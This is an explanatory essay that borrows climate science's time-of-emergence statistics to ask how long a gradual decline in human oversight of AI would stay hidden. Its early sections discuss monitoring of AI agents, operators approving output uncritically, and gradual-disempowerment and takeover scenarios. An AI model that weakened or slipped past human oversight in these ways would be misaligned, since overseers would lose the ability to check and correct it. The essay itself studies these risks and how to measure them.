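# Time of emergence in climate science, and how early growing dependence on AI could be measured

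## What time of emergence means, and why it is asked about human oversight of AI

In climate science, the time of emergence is the date when a lasting change, such as warming, sea level rise or a shift in rainfall, first stands out from ordinary year-to-year variation by a stated criterion. Researchers use it to work out when a trend becomes visible in a given place, and when conditions there have moved beyond what people know how to cope with.

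The same question can be asked about any slow change in a noisy measurement, including a change in human oversight of AI. If people were gradually losing the ability to check and correct AI systems, the loss would at first be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, and would become clear in the records only at some later date.

### Signal and noise

In the 1930s two observers, Kincer and Callendar, noticed that temperatures were rising. Nobody could say at the time whether they had found a long-term trend or a natural fluctuation, because the signal had not yet emerged from the noise. *Framing, Context and Methods*, by Chen, Rojas and colleagues, recounts this episode. The chapter opens the 2021 scientific assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

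The signal is the lasting change being studied. The noise is variation in the measured quantity that the signal does not cause. It is usually given as a standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical year is from the average. The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the change divided by that standard deviation.

Climate scientists also sort variation by its source. Forced change has an outside cause, such as greenhouse gases, a volcanic eruption or a change in the sun's output. Internal variability happens without an outside cause, and the best-known example is El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. Forced change can still be noise, depending on what is being studied. A volcanic eruption forces a cooling, for example, which is noise to someone looking for greenhouse warming.

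Chen and colleagues describe 100 simulations from a single climate model, all with the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences, differing only in the timing of internal fluctuations. British summers get warmer over the long run, but between 2011 and 2021 they warm in some simulations and cool in others. In the regional examples, internal variability can largely hide or exaggerate the long-term trend for more than 20 years. The real world provides only one run, and if it resembled one of the cooling simulations, 11 summers of accurate thermometer readings would show no sign of the long-term warming.

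Ocean heat content, by contrast, has very similar trends in all the simulations over the same 11 years. How soon a change shows therefore depends heavily on what people measure.

### Two questions under one name

People use "emergence" to mean either the moment when a trend can first be distinguished from chance or the moment when conditions leave the range that people and institutions are used to.

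The glossary in the IPCC's *AR6 WGI AnnexVII* defines detection and emergence separately. A change is detected when internal variability alone would be unlikely to produce it, for example with a probability below 10%. A change has emerged when it exceeds natural variations by a chosen signal-to-noise threshold, such as 1 or 2. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to state the threshold whenever they can, because a claim of emergence means little without it.

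A trend test uses every year in the record to check whether chance could have produced the overall slope, while the range test compares the accumulated change with the scatter of single years. Suppose, for illustration, that summers somewhere vary independently with a standard deviation of 1°C, and that the place warms by 0.01°C a year. The slope of a line fitted to the data would typically reach twice its standard error, a common mark of significance, after about 80 years. The warming would take 100 years to equal one standard deviation and 200 to equal two. At 0.1°C a year, the warming would pass one standard deviation after 10 years, but the slope would typically take about 17 to become significant. A fast change can therefore leave the familiar range before the record is long enough to confirm a trend.

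The distinction between detection and emergence caused a public row in 2025. Dessler (2025), in *Is this the most embarrassing error in the DOE Climate Working Group*, said that a US Department of Energy report confused the two. Pielke, in *Bunk from the Brink*, answered that Dessler was the one who did not understand the science. Rice (2025), in *Emergence vs Detection & Attribution*, took Dessler's side. They were arguing about an IPCC table that some commentators had cited as proof that scientists had not yet detected changes in most kinds of extreme weather. On Rice's reading, the table lists when various kinds of weather leave their old range by more than one standard deviation. Rice argues that researchers can detect a trend, and trace it to human influence, before the weather has left its old range.

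Dessler and Rice have the stronger case, at least on the wording of the glossary. But the confusion can be traced to a respected paper, *Time of emergence of climate signals* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2012). Hawkins and Sutton begin by saying that we can be confident of having detected a significant change only if the signal is large enough relative to background variability. A few lines later, they also use this ratio to identify the point at which a change starts to do serious damage.

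That damage is why people planning for adaptation cared about conditions leaving the familiar range. Crops, buildings and public services have adjusted to the usual variability of their location, so Hawkins and Sutton expect the major impacts when conditions move outside it. They cite research on crop yields, where uncertainty about future temperature often matters more than uncertainty about rainfall, because temperature is heading much further outside the range to which the crop has adapted. The size of a change has to be judged against this usual variability. The Arctic has warmed the most, but its temperatures also vary the most from year to year. Tropical regions have warmed less, but the change there is easier to see because their temperatures vary so little from year to year.

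Earlier studies had measured noise as the variability of 20-year averages. Hawkins and Sutton used the variability of single years and seasons because they thought it more relevant to adaptation policy. This variability is larger, so it gives later dates of emergence.

Neither test identifies a cause. Detection shows only that something has changed more than chance would plausibly explain, and weighing the possible causes is a further step, called attribution. A company might establish that its reviewers miss more faults than they did three years ago and still not know whether AI, heavier workloads or staff turnover was responsible.

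### Human oversight and AI dependence

*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) reports that researchers usually use "human oversight" to mean people supervising AI systems while the systems are running. The work ranges from monitoring autonomous vehicles, which can require a response within seconds, to reviewing AI used in courts, which is usually less urgent. Studying a slow decline in oversight requires a definition based on more than job titles, because a reviewer who approves everything still holds the post but no longer provides oversight. Human oversight here therefore means people's ability, in practice, to notice, judge, correct or stop what AI systems do.

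AI dependence is the degree to which a person or institution could no longer do a task adequately if AI were withdrawn. It often accompanies weak oversight, but either can occur without the other. A hospital department might catch nearly all of its AI system's mistakes and still be unable to get through a week's scans without it. An official might approve AI-drafted letters without checking them, even though she could have written them herself.

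Oversight is itself a detection problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues that a system is misbehaving. The cues have to be available in time, and the overseer has to notice them. Poor interfaces, short viewing times, waning attention or too little training can prevent that. Measuring a decline in oversight adds a second detection problem, because somebody else has to notice that overseers are catching fewer faults in the AI system's work than they used to.

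There is some evidence that people overseeing AI won't report a decline in their own oversight. People who described their work with AI for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked more or less carefully depending on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. Much of this was a sensible way to save effort, but some accounts suggested that oversight had slipped without the person noticing at the time. People could go on prompting and approving while attending only to whether the final result worked. One participant said that AI made the work faster and that "my coding skills are getting rusty". These personal accounts can show that such lapses happen, but not how common they are or whether they are growing. *Looks Fine to Me* also found no single behaviour that reliably marked good or bad oversight, so oversight would be hard to measure with one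 number.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar, drawing on 14 expert interviews. As AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) prove useful, operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. The paper argues that detecting this requires monitoring how people respond to the agent rather than what the agent does. The finding rests on expert judgement and a literature review. No one has yet followed a group of operators over several years and published how their behaviour changed.

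### A decline in small steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the underlying worry. It argues that humanity could lose its influence through many small shifts, none of which need look alarming, even if no AI schemes or seizes control. Most other scenarios of AI catastrophe involve a sudden seizure of control.

They start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well. This is partly because people control these systems deliberately, such as through voting and consumer choice, and partly, though less visibly, because the systems need people. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people leverage. If AI takes over the labour and thinking, people lose that leverage, and their deliberate control weakens with it. Where institutions already reward outcomes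 that are bad for people, capable AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively. Trouble in one system then spreads to others, as when a company turns economic power into political influence. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes.

Local advantage drives each step. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose out to one that doesn't. Workers and employers may stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, so the skill can decline before the automation arrives. The economy may boom throughout. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that the first firms and politicians to hand decisions to AI succeed, which encourages their rivals to follow.

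This argument rests on incentives, not measurement, and people have doubted it on several grounds. 80,000 Hours, which says it is very uncertain about the likelihood, notes that advanced AI might help people solve the problem, and that AI systems that aren't scheming may be very unlikely to contribute to an existential catastrophe. These doubts are about how badly things would end, and they leave open whether human oversight is weakening in the meantime.

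Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises an objection that bears more directly on measurement. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues allow only for feedback that makes matters worse, whereas real societies reflect on what is happening to them, argue about it, organise and resist. He even expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause serious disruption before any technological threshold is reached. He describes his historical parallels as mainly heuristic, but the omission is real. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether humans would notice and coordinate to stop the process, but they answer "Not necessarily", since pressure in one part of society undermines the defences in another.

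Much of this disagreement depends on when people would notice. Fear can mobilise the public without any statistics, and Jedlička may well be right that it will. But people tend to resist what they can see, such as lost jobs, and a fall in the share of errors that reviewers catch is invisible until somebody measures it. His objection also matters for anyone borrowing methods from climate science. The simplest calculations assume a steady trend, but a society that reacts to its own decline could change or reverse that trend.

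Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to detect and quantify disempowerment, and they suggest some measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also note that many of the societal systems involved have no outside reference point. Climate scientists partly avoid this problem because they can simulate a world without human influence and estimate the noise from that simulation, but nobody can do the same for a law firm or a ministry.

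The question about oversight therefore has two parts: how many years would pass before a decline showed, and how large would it be by then? A decline that shows sooner can also be larger when it does. In the invented example of the summers, the fast warming became visible in roughly a fifth of the time the slow warming took, but by then it had reached 1.7°C, compared with about 0.8°C for the slow one. The size matters because institutions, like crops, are adapted to a normal range. A second signature or an audit of one file in fifty is adequate if reviewers miss about as much as they always have, but may not be if they miss three times as much.

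It takes time to detect the effects of a remedy, too. The IPCC also uses "emergence" for the date when the effect of cutting emissions should become visible. Similarly, an employer that retrained its reviewers would need time to learn whether the training had worked.

Kulveit and colleagues give no date by which a decline would show. A narrow search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no time-of-emergence estimate for human oversight or AI dependence, though one may exist elsewhere. Without such an estimate, any figure for how long a decline would stay hidden has to assume a rate of decline and a level of noise.

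## Statistical theory: how long a record must be before a trend shows

A line or two of arithmetic is enough to calculate how long a change would stay hidden, given an assumed rate of change and level of noise. The arithmetic differs for the two meanings of emergence, and the resulting dates for the same place can be more than 30 years apart.

### When a change leaves its usual range

To date the moment when conditions leave their usual range, a researcher finds the first year in which the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, usually 1 or 2. If the change grows by the same amount every year, the wait is

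lead time in years = k × noise / trend per year

where k is the threshold. This is why the slow warming in the invented example of the summers needed 100 years to reach a ratio of 1. A trend twice as fast halves the wait. The size of the change at the end of the wait is the same however fast the trend is, because the rule fixes it at k standard deviations.

Real changes rarely follow a straight line, so researchers have to decide which part of a record is signal. In Climate Lab Book's *The signal, the noise & the time of emergence*, Ed Hawkins (of the Hawkins and Sutton paper) fitted a smooth curve with up to three turning points to each place's annual temperatures from 1900 to 2013, and treated departures from the curve as noise. A reader pointed out that a more flexible curve would leave less noise and so give earlier emergence dates. Hawkins agreed that any choice of signal is somewhat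 arbitrary, and when he tried a simpler curve, some regions emerged earlier and others later. The timing of random fluctuations could also make neighbouring regions emerge more than a decade apart.

Hawkins took the first year in which the ratio crossed the threshold permanently. Most researchers impose a similar condition, according to Li, Thompson and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Lead Time Required for a Linear Trend to Emerge*. It prevents a chance run of hot years from counting as emergence, but it also means that nobody can identify the time of emergence when it arrives. Suppose the ratio passes 1 in 2010, falls back below it in 2013, and passes 1 again in 2016, this time for good. The time of emergence is 2016, but in that year nobody could have distinguished the lasting crossing from the earlier one. Researchers working with a climate simulation can check whether a crossing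 lasts by looking ahead to 2100. People working with a real record have to wait, and can only say that the ratio has stayed above the threshold so far. New data also change the fitted curve, which can move a date that seemed settled.

Li and colleagues also object to the threshold rule because a fixed ratio doesn't correspond to any particular level of statistical confidence. A change of two standard deviations over 100 years is supported by far more data than the same change over 10 years, but the rule treats them alike. To say how confident we should be that a trend is real, we need to know how uncertain its slope is.

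### Why longer records help so much

If we fit a straight line to a series of yearly values, random highs and lows will tilt it a little. A longer record reduces this tilt in two ways.

A longer record makes the estimated slope of a trend more precise in two ways. First, the highs and lows have more chance to cancel out, so the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of years, as with any average. Second, the line has a longer base. If one end is fixed and the other is misplaced by 1°C, a 10-year line is wrong by 0.1°C a year, while a 100-year line is wrong by only 0.01°C a year. This error is inversely proportional to the number of years itself. Together, the two effects make the slope's uncertainty inversely proportional to the record length to the power 3/2. Doubling the record makes the slope about 2.8 times as precise, and quadrupling it makes the slope eight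 times as precise.

For yearly values that vary independently, the standard error of the slope, which is the typical size of its chance error, is about 3.5 × noise / n^(3/2), where n is the number of years. By convention, a trend counts as significant at the 5% level when its slope is at least about twice the standard error, because a record with no trend would produce a slope that steep, up or down, only about 5% of the time. Setting the trend equal to twice its standard error and solving for the number of years gives the formula that Li and colleagues published:

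T ≈ 3.6 × (noise / trend per year)^(2/3)

They offer this as a back-of-the-envelope version for records of about 15 years or more in which one year's noise doesn't depend on the previous year's. They also assume that the trend is a straight line and that the noise follows a bell curve whose width stays the same over time.

The power of 2/3 strongly affects how large a change will be by the time somebody detects it. Doubling the trend shortens the wait by only 37%, so the change at detection is 26% larger. Halving the noise also shortens the wait by 37%, but the trend is no faster, so the change at detection is 37% smaller. A less noisy measurement therefore allows a change to be detected sooner and while it is smaller, whatever its speed.

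The formula also explains why a trend sometimes becomes significant before conditions leave their usual range and sometimes after. The order depends on the ratio of the noise to the yearly trend. If the ratio is more than 48, the trend becomes significant before the change reaches one standard deviation. For the summers, the ratio was 100 with the slow warming, so the trend became significant first. With the fast warming it was 10, so the change reached one standard deviation first.

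### London's winters

Li and colleagues tried their method on 30 simulations from one climate model, covering 1970 to 2015. At the model's grid point closest to London, the winter warming trend became significant after 41 years, in 2011. The warming would take 74 years to reach twice the noise. These two definitions of emergence give dates 33 years apart for the same winters in the same model.

The paper prints rounded inputs, which don't reproduce its published figures. Noise of 0.6 K and a trend of 0.02 K a year (a change of 1 K equals a change of 1°C) have a noise-to-trend ratio of 30 and give about 35 and 60 years. A ratio near 37 reproduces both published figures, and an unrounded trend of about 0.016 K a year would produce that ratio.

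Noise accounts for most of the differences between places in how long warming takes to show. Winter temperatures in central Siberia vary from year to year with a standard deviation of about 2 K, so warming takes longer to show there than in London. Near Jakarta the standard deviation is 0.2 K, and warming shows sooner.

To check the formula, Li and colleagues counted how many of the 30 simulations had warmed by each year. They looked for the first year from which at least 29 consistently showed warming. The map of these dates closely resembled the map from the formula.

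By the date the formula gives, 29 of 30 simulations have warmed, but only about half of all records would show a significant trend. The true trend at that date is exactly as large as the margin of error, and chance makes the slope in any single record steeper or shallower than the true trend about equally often. Someone testing London's actual winters in 2011 would therefore have had about an even chance of finding a significant trend, even if the model were perfect.

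### Allowing for bad luck, and for noise with a memory

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. At Li's date, the test has a power of about 50%. People planning a monitoring programme usually want higher power, and *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) calculates how long they would have to monitor to reach 90%.

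The true trend then has to be 3.3 times its standard error instead of 2. The extra 1.3 is an allowance for bad luck, since an estimate falls short by more than 1.3 standard errors only about one time in ten. For monthly data, the number of years needed is

n = (3.3 × A × noise / trend per year)^(2/3), where A = √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))

The symbol φ stands for autocorrelation, the tendency of one measurement to resemble the one before it. It is 0 when this month's noise doesn't help predict next month's, and close to 1 when the two are nearly the same.

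With no autocorrelation, this formula reduces to about 2.2 × (noise / trend)^(2/3). Its multiplier is smaller than Li's because the noise here is the standard deviation of single months, which is larger than that of yearly averages. After adjusting for this, the two formulas differ only in their statistical power. Raising the power from 50% to 90% makes the wait about 1.4 times as long, so the 41 years for London would become about 57.

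Autocorrelation lengthens the wait to detect a trend because it produces runs of high or low values that look like trends. *Trend Analysis*, Shea's guide for users of climate data, notes that a series of N values may contain fewer than N independent ones. With an autocorrelation φ of 0.5, a long record of N values is equivalent to only about N/3 independent ones. This makes the slope 1.73 times as uncertain and the wait about 1.44 times as long.

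Weatherhead and colleagues give many worked cases. The ones below all have monthly noise equal to 10% of the average value. The last column is the trend multiplied by the wait.

| Trend | Autocorrelation (φ) | Years needed for 90% power | Change by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% per decade | 0 | 16.3 | 8% |
| 5% per decade | 0.5 | 23.4 | 12% |
| 1% per decade | 0 | 47.8 | 5% |
| 1% per decade | 0.5 | 68.7 | 7% |

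Ignoring the autocorrelation in the faster case would make the estimated detection time seven years too short. It would also understate the uncertainty of the slope, which could lead a researcher to report a trend that doesn't exist.

A planner has to estimate φ from data, which takes much longer than estimating the size of the noise, where a few years of monthly readings are enough. Weatherhead and colleagues illustrate this with ozone measurements from Tateno in Japan, where the formula gives a wait of 13.6 years to detect a trend of 3% per decade. If the planner had estimated φ from two years of data, the plausible range for the wait would be 9 to 20 years, and with five years of data it would be about 11 to 17. So even when the formula is right, error in φ can make the estimated wait wrong by several years.

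The time needed to detect a trend also depends heavily on where measurements are made. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that detecting a trend of 5% per decade in ozone near the ground would take 12 years at Cape Grim in Tasmania and 56 in Samoa. The least noisy site isn't always the best, because the expected trend may be smaller there. For ultraviolet radiation, a trend of 5% per decade would take 16 years to detect in Tucson and 20 in Detroit. But the researchers expected a larger trend in Detroit, and detecting the expected trends would take 26 years there and 30 in Tucson. Similarly, the quantity likely to change most may be so noisy that a smaller change in a steadier one can be detected sooner.

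### Sudden jumps in the measurements

These calculations all assume that people measure the same thing in the same way throughout the record. In practice, instruments break, stations move, and new staff follow new procedures. Any of these can cause a level shift, which is a sudden, lasting jump in the series. Rewording a survey question can have the same effect.

An analyst who overlooks a level shift may mistake it for a trend. A jump halfway through a 10-year record adds a false slope to the fitted line, equal to 15% of the jump per year. Ultraviolet readings in Albuquerque between 1978 and 1990 seemed to fall by 0.85% a year, and because this was four times the standard error, it looked like very strong evidence of a decline. When Weatherhead and colleagues allowed for a drop of about 9% in September 1986, the estimate became a rise of 0.1% a year, with a standard error more than three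 times as large, so there was no longer any sign of a trend.

Allowing for the jump lengthens the record needed to detect a trend. An analyst who knows when the jump happened but not how large it was cannot compare the level before with the level after, so she can use only the slopes within each part. If the jump comes halfway, each half gives a slope 2.8 times as uncertain as that of the full record. Averaging the two slopes reduces this to twice as uncertain, and she needs up to 1.59 times as many years to reach the same statistical power. A jump a quarter or three-quarters of the way through requires about 1.3 times as many years. With noise and autocorrelation typical of American ultraviolet stations, a trend of 1% a year would take 11.9 years to detect with no jump, 15.7 with a jump a quarter of the way through, and 18.9 with a jump in the middle.

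People can avoid much of this penalty by running the old and new instruments side by side for a while, so that they can measure the jump. Weatherhead and colleagues considered a 10-year record with a φ of 0.5 and a jump in the middle. Without any information about the size of the jump, the slope was about 1.8 times as uncertain as it would have been with no jump. A good comparison between the instruments reduced that to 1.2 times. But somebody has to arrange the overlap before the old instrument is retired, when there may not yet be a trend to see.

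### Does testing every year raise false alarms?

The formulas give how long someone must wait if they test for a trend only once, at the end of the wait. People who are worried about a trend are more likely to test every year until they detect one. Li and colleagues warn that stepping through a record this way increases the number of false positives, and they count avoiding this as an advantage of their own formula.

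Each test on a record with no trend has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests would raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Tests on a growing record share most of their data, so their chance of at least one false alarm is lower than 64% but still well above 5%.

Those who use the threshold rule can answer that this is why they require a permanent crossing, since false alarms tend to fade as more years come in. Li and colleagues used the same safeguard when they required the simulations to show warming in every later year as well. It works for studying the past, but it isn't much use to someone who has to decide this year whether to act.

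I don't think Li's formula really escapes the problem either, at least for someone watching a trend as it happens. 

Li and colleagues calculated the trend and the noise from the whole period from 1970 to 2015. Someone in 1995 would not have had those numbers and would have been back to testing every year. They could choose the test date in advance, or demand stronger evidence at each test so that the overall chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. Either precaution would miss some of the early detections that annual testing without it would have produced.

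### Could slow natural swings pass for a trend?

Weatherhead's correction for autocorrelation assumes that noise has a short memory. If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.5, the correlation between months two apart is 0.25, and between months ten apart it is about a thousandth. In *Nature's style*, Cohn and Lins (2005) asked what would happen if the correlation faded much more slowly, so that warm or wet spells could last for decades without any outside cause.

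In one simulation study, researchers ran several trend tests on artificial records that had no trend and were between 100 and 2,000 values long. When the records had as much long memory as has been reported for many natural records, the ordinary test found a "significant" trend about half the time. A test that allowed for short memory did better, but it still raised false alarms at about five times the intended rate with the strongest long memory tested. Longer records made little difference.

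Cohn and Lins then analyzed northern hemisphere temperatures from 1856 to 2002. Every method gave a warming of roughly 0.5°C per century, but the probability of such a steep slope arising without an underlying trend depended on the assumed noise. It was about 2 in a billion billion billion if the years were independent, about 5 in 100 billion with short memory, and about 1% with long memory. With both kinds of memory it was about 7%, which is not significant by the usual standard. They accepted that the planet had warmed, but suggested that natural dynamics might be the reason.

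Part of the reply to Cohn and Lins is in their own paper. Scientists have argued since 1951 about whether natural records have long memory, and Cohn and Lins say the idea has been neither discredited nor universally accepted. They also cite a study of American rivers in which the records were so short that either short or long memory could explain them.

The larger problem with their suggestion is that a test on one temperature series leaves out nearly everything else scientists know about the climate. A result of 7% is weak evidence against chance, but it isn't evidence that the warming was natural. The case for human influence also draws on physics and many other measurements. Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues (2021), in *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*, describe human influence as known beyond reasonable doubt.

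Climate scientists can also estimate noise from a control run, a simulation without human influence. Li and colleagues compared 1,380 years of a control run with three other ways of estimating the noise and got very similar results. This agreement gives more confidence in the estimated size of the noise than in its memory, because a model might lack the slowest natural swings.

Cohn and Lins are still right that the significance of a trend depends on what we assume about the noise, and this matters most where no control run exists. Their adjusted test, which allows for long memory, was only slightly worse than the ordinary one at finding real trends in records of 100 values with no long memory, so little is lost by using it on a long record. With 10 or 15 yearly values, nobody could tell long memory from short, so choosing between them would be little more than a guess.

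### Who should bear the burden of proof?

A 5% significance level limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed changes. Mann, Lloyd and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing climate change impacts on extreme weather events*, argue that this priority should be reversed when a missed change could kill people.

The simulation covered 100 sites over 64 years. Each year, the weather at each site was either more or less extreme than average. In an unchanged climate the two were equally likely, while in the changed climate 60% of years were above average. One forecaster assumed even odds at each site until a test rejected them at the 5% level. The other used a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior belief and adjusts it with each batch of data.

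After 64 years, the test had rejected even odds at only about half the sites, although the climate had changed at all of them. When 75% of years were above average, it had done so at more than half the sites after 16 years. The Bayesian forecasts had smaller errors where the climate had changed, and similar errors where it hadn't. Mann and colleagues also argue on ethical grounds that scientists who wait for 95% confidence before reporting a danger are protecting their reputations while leaving the public at risk. They compare this with drug regulation, where companies have to show that their products are safe and regulators don't wait for proof of harm.

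Stott, Karoly and Zwiers (2017), who work on detection and attribution, replied in the same journal with *Is the choice of statistical paradigm critical in extreme event attribution studies?* They say that researchers in their field mostly estimate how likely an event is with and without human influence, rather than running tests, and can use either Bayesian or conventional methods to do so. A strong prior belief can also mislead people. For example, scientists expect a warmer world to have heavier extreme rainfall overall, but winter rainfall in southwestern Australia has declined. A planner who assumed the global pattern might spend scarce money on protection against the wrong hazard.

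As this reply shows, the conventional forecaster does badly because the simulation's rules require him to ignore his data until they are statistically significant. He could have used the observed share of bad years from the start, with a margin of error, without adopting Bayesian methods. The simulation is therefore a good argument against withholding estimates until they pass a significance test, but a weaker argument for any particular school of statistics.

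Stott and colleagues say that whether "no human influence" is the right starting assumption depends on who will use the answer and the consequences of their mistakes. Lloyd and Oreskes (2018) take a similar position in *Climate Change Attribution*, where they say that no approach is right or wrong in any absolute sense, because society may worry more about overestimating harm in some situations and more about underestimating it in others. The two groups still disagree, mostly about how often climate scientists are in the second situation.

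Lloyd and colleagues think that climate scientists' standards of proof are often too strict, particularly when their findings are used in court. Civil courts in the United States and Britain require only that a claim be more likely than not, which is a much lower standard. Lloyd and colleagues cite a 2019 assessment of tropical cyclones by Knutson and colleagues, which judged the evidence by both standards. Under the strict standard, Knutson and colleagues had low confidence that human influence on cyclone intensity was detectable in any ocean basin. Under "more likely than not", 10 of the 11 authors concluded that the strongest cyclones had become detectably more intense worldwide since the early 1980s, and eight of them concluded that human influence had contributed.

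The two standards are hard to compare. Significance at the 5% level means that chance alone would produce data at least this extreme no more than 5% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. To get from a test result to "more likely than not", we also need to judge how plausible the claim was beforehand, which brings us back to the argument about priors.

A lower threshold for accepting a trend shortens the wait to detect one but raises more false alarms. If we accept a trend in London's winters once its slope is one standard error from zero instead of two, the wait for a 50% chance of detection falls from 41 years to about 26, and the wait for a 90% chance falls from about 57 to about 45. But a single test on a record with no trend would then raise a false alarm about 32% of the time instead of 5%. A test with that false alarm rate would be a poor basis for building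 an expensive sea wall, but it could be reasonable if an alarm only leads to a closer look.

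## Climate simulations and records: when changes emerged and when they were noticed

The formulas require a trend and a noise level. Few places have a weather record long enough to estimate both reliably, so climate scientists often take them from simulations and then compare the results with measurements.

### How Hawkins and Sutton dated the emergence of warming

Hawkins and Sutton took one simulation of the years 1950 to 2099 from each of 15 global climate models. They repeated the same calculation at every point on a map grid.

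Hawkins and Sutton estimated the signal by smoothing the model's global average temperature and using regression to find how much the local temperature changed for each degree of global change. If a place warmed by 1.5°C for every 1°C of global warming, its signal was 1.5 times the smoothed global change since the 1986–2005 average. The global average fluctuates much less than the temperature of any one place, so a run of hot local summers is less likely to be mistaken for the signal. The method assumes that local and global temperatures keep changing in the same proportion. They say this has worked well for the past but might fail if greenhouse gases and aerosols (fine particles in the air, many of which cool the climate) stopped changing together. When they tried the method on 10 simulations from a single model, the emergence dates had a standard deviation of less than three years.

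They took the noise from each model's control run and dated emergence with thresholds of 1 and 2.

In the median result, many tropical regions pass a ratio of 1 within about a decade of the paper's publication in 2012, and a ratio of 2 before 2030. Many places outside the tropics don't pass 2 until after 2060.

In the three regions that Hawkins and Sutton examined closely, the dates from individual models were spread over at least 30 years, and in some regions as much as 60. Researchers already knew that models differ in how much warming they project, and in some high-latitude regions the projections for 2040 differed by more than 3°C. Fewer people had noticed that the models also differ in noise, by up to a factor of three in some regions. Giving every model the same noise didn't consistently narrow the range of dates, and neither did giving every model the same signal, so both differences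 matter.

The range was especially wide under the lowest of the three emissions pathways. The emergence of a slower change is harder to predict because different models cross their thresholds at more widely spread dates. For example, if one model needs 1°C of warming for emergence and another needs 2°C, they cross 25 years apart at 0.04°C a year and 50 years apart at 0.02°C a year.

### Why the tropics came first

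Noise varies much more from place to place than warming does. *Observed emergence of the climate change signal* (Hawkins, Frame and colleagues, 2020) reports that nearly everywhere has warmed by more than 1°C since the late 19th century, and many regions by more than 2°C. In Li's simulations, noise differed tenfold between Siberia and Jakarta.

As an invented example, suppose one place warms steadily by 1°C over a century and has noise of 0.25°C, while another warms by 2°C and has noise of 1°C. If a signal emerges when the signal-to-noise ratio reaches 2, it emerges in the first place after 50 years and 0.5°C of warming, and in the second after 100 years and 2°C of warming. The signal emerges sooner in the first place, even though it warms more slowly, because the noise there is lower.

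A strong signal can still determine which changes emerge first. Hawkins and Sutton found that warming in the central Arctic emerged 5 to 10 years sooner in autumn and winter than in spring and summer, mainly because the Arctic warms more in the cold months.

Averaging over a larger area also reduces noise, so warming usually emerges in a region's average temperature earlier than at a typical place within it. The regional average helps show whether the region is warming, but it is less useful to a farmer, whose crops have to survive the weather on one farm.

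### How precisely can anyone state a date?

In 2013 Camilo Mora and colleagues published much more precise dates in *Nature*. They looked for the year after which the climate would stay outside the range between its lowest and highest historical values. Using 39 models, they put the global average date for temperature at 2047 under high emissions and 2069 under moderate emissions. For many tropical cities, they gave a margin of about two years either way.

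Hawkins and 12 co-authors replied in 2014 that some of the dates were too early and all of them were too precise. Mora's group answered that their conclusions were unchanged. Hawkins then went through that answer line by line on his own website, Climate Lab Book, where he quotes both sides but assesses the dispute from his own.

The main dispute was about the margin of error. Mora's group had used the standard error of the mean, which measures the precision of the average across 39 models. It shrinks toward zero as researchers add models, even though the real climate becomes no more predictable. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical model is from the average, equals the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of models. For 39 models, a standard error of two years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12 years.

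Mora's group defended their choice by arguing that the average of many models matches the observed climate better than most single models do. Hawkins replied that a model can match today's average climate and still be wrong about the future, because future warming depends on feedbacks, such as changes in cloud, that a comparison with today's average barely tests. Hawkins also argued that the real climate will follow only one course, with its own hot and cold years, and that averaging many simulations smooths out such variations. The models also share components, and one study found that they were equivalent to only about eight independent models, which by itself would double Mora's margins.

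The critics also objected to the use of simulations that stop in 2100. A place counted as having left its old range only if it never went back, but a simulation that ends in 2100 cannot include a cool year in 2105. Late departures therefore look permanent partly because few simulated years follow them. Mora's group had also entered 2100 for any place that hadn't left its range by then. For the moderate pathway, the critics checked 13 models that continued to 2300. Seven gave similar global dates, but the other six gave much later ones, and one model's date moved from about 2080 to about 2250.

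Mora's group replied that using the median instead of the mean changed little, moving the global date from 2069 to 2076 with moderate emissions and from 2047 to 2045 with high ones. This is a fair defence of the central estimate but not of the margins of error. For example, Mora's group said that 67% of the planet would have left its historical climate range by 2080 with moderate emissions, while the critics' figures for individual models ran from about 35% to 85%.

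*Nature* asked Scott Power of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology to assess the exchange. A reader's comment on Climate Lab Book quotes him as concluding that the critics' estimate of the timing was more appropriate, but that "important conclusions" of the original paper remained valid. Hawkins agreed that the tropics would change first, but said scientists already knew that. The critics were right about precision, since a planner in a tropical city who believed the two-year margin would have been badly misled.

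### Do the models contain enough noise?

The critics' wider margins still depend on the models having realistic internal variability. Hawkins and Sutton found that their models had up to 20% too much year-to-year variability in northern regions outside the tropics, which would make the emergence dates there too late. Recent work on slower fluctuations suggests that models have too little variability of that kind, which would make emergence dates too early.

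In *Lacking oceanic-driven internal multidecadal climate variability is compensated by forced variability*, Hébert and Laepple (2025) compared observed temperatures with 270 simulations, 30 from each of nine models. They removed the part of each temperature series that followed carbon dioxide and examined the remaining swings lasting 30 to 80 years. These swings could come from inside the climate system, mostly the oceans, or from outside influences such as volcanoes and aerosols.

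They separated outside influences from internal variability by comparing temperature swings over land and sea. Outside influences change land temperatures more than ocean temperatures, because water warms and cools slowly. If these influences caused most of the slow swings, the swings should be larger over land. The models generally showed this pattern across the northern mid-latitudes, but the observations showed the reverse. Models with more internal variability came closer to the observations, though even the best did not match them consistently.

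Hébert and Laepple conclude that ocean-driven variability may be too weak in many models, and that an overly strong response to outside influences may hide the error by making the total variability look right. This matters for emergence dates because a control run leaves out human influences and would lack the compensating part of the variability.

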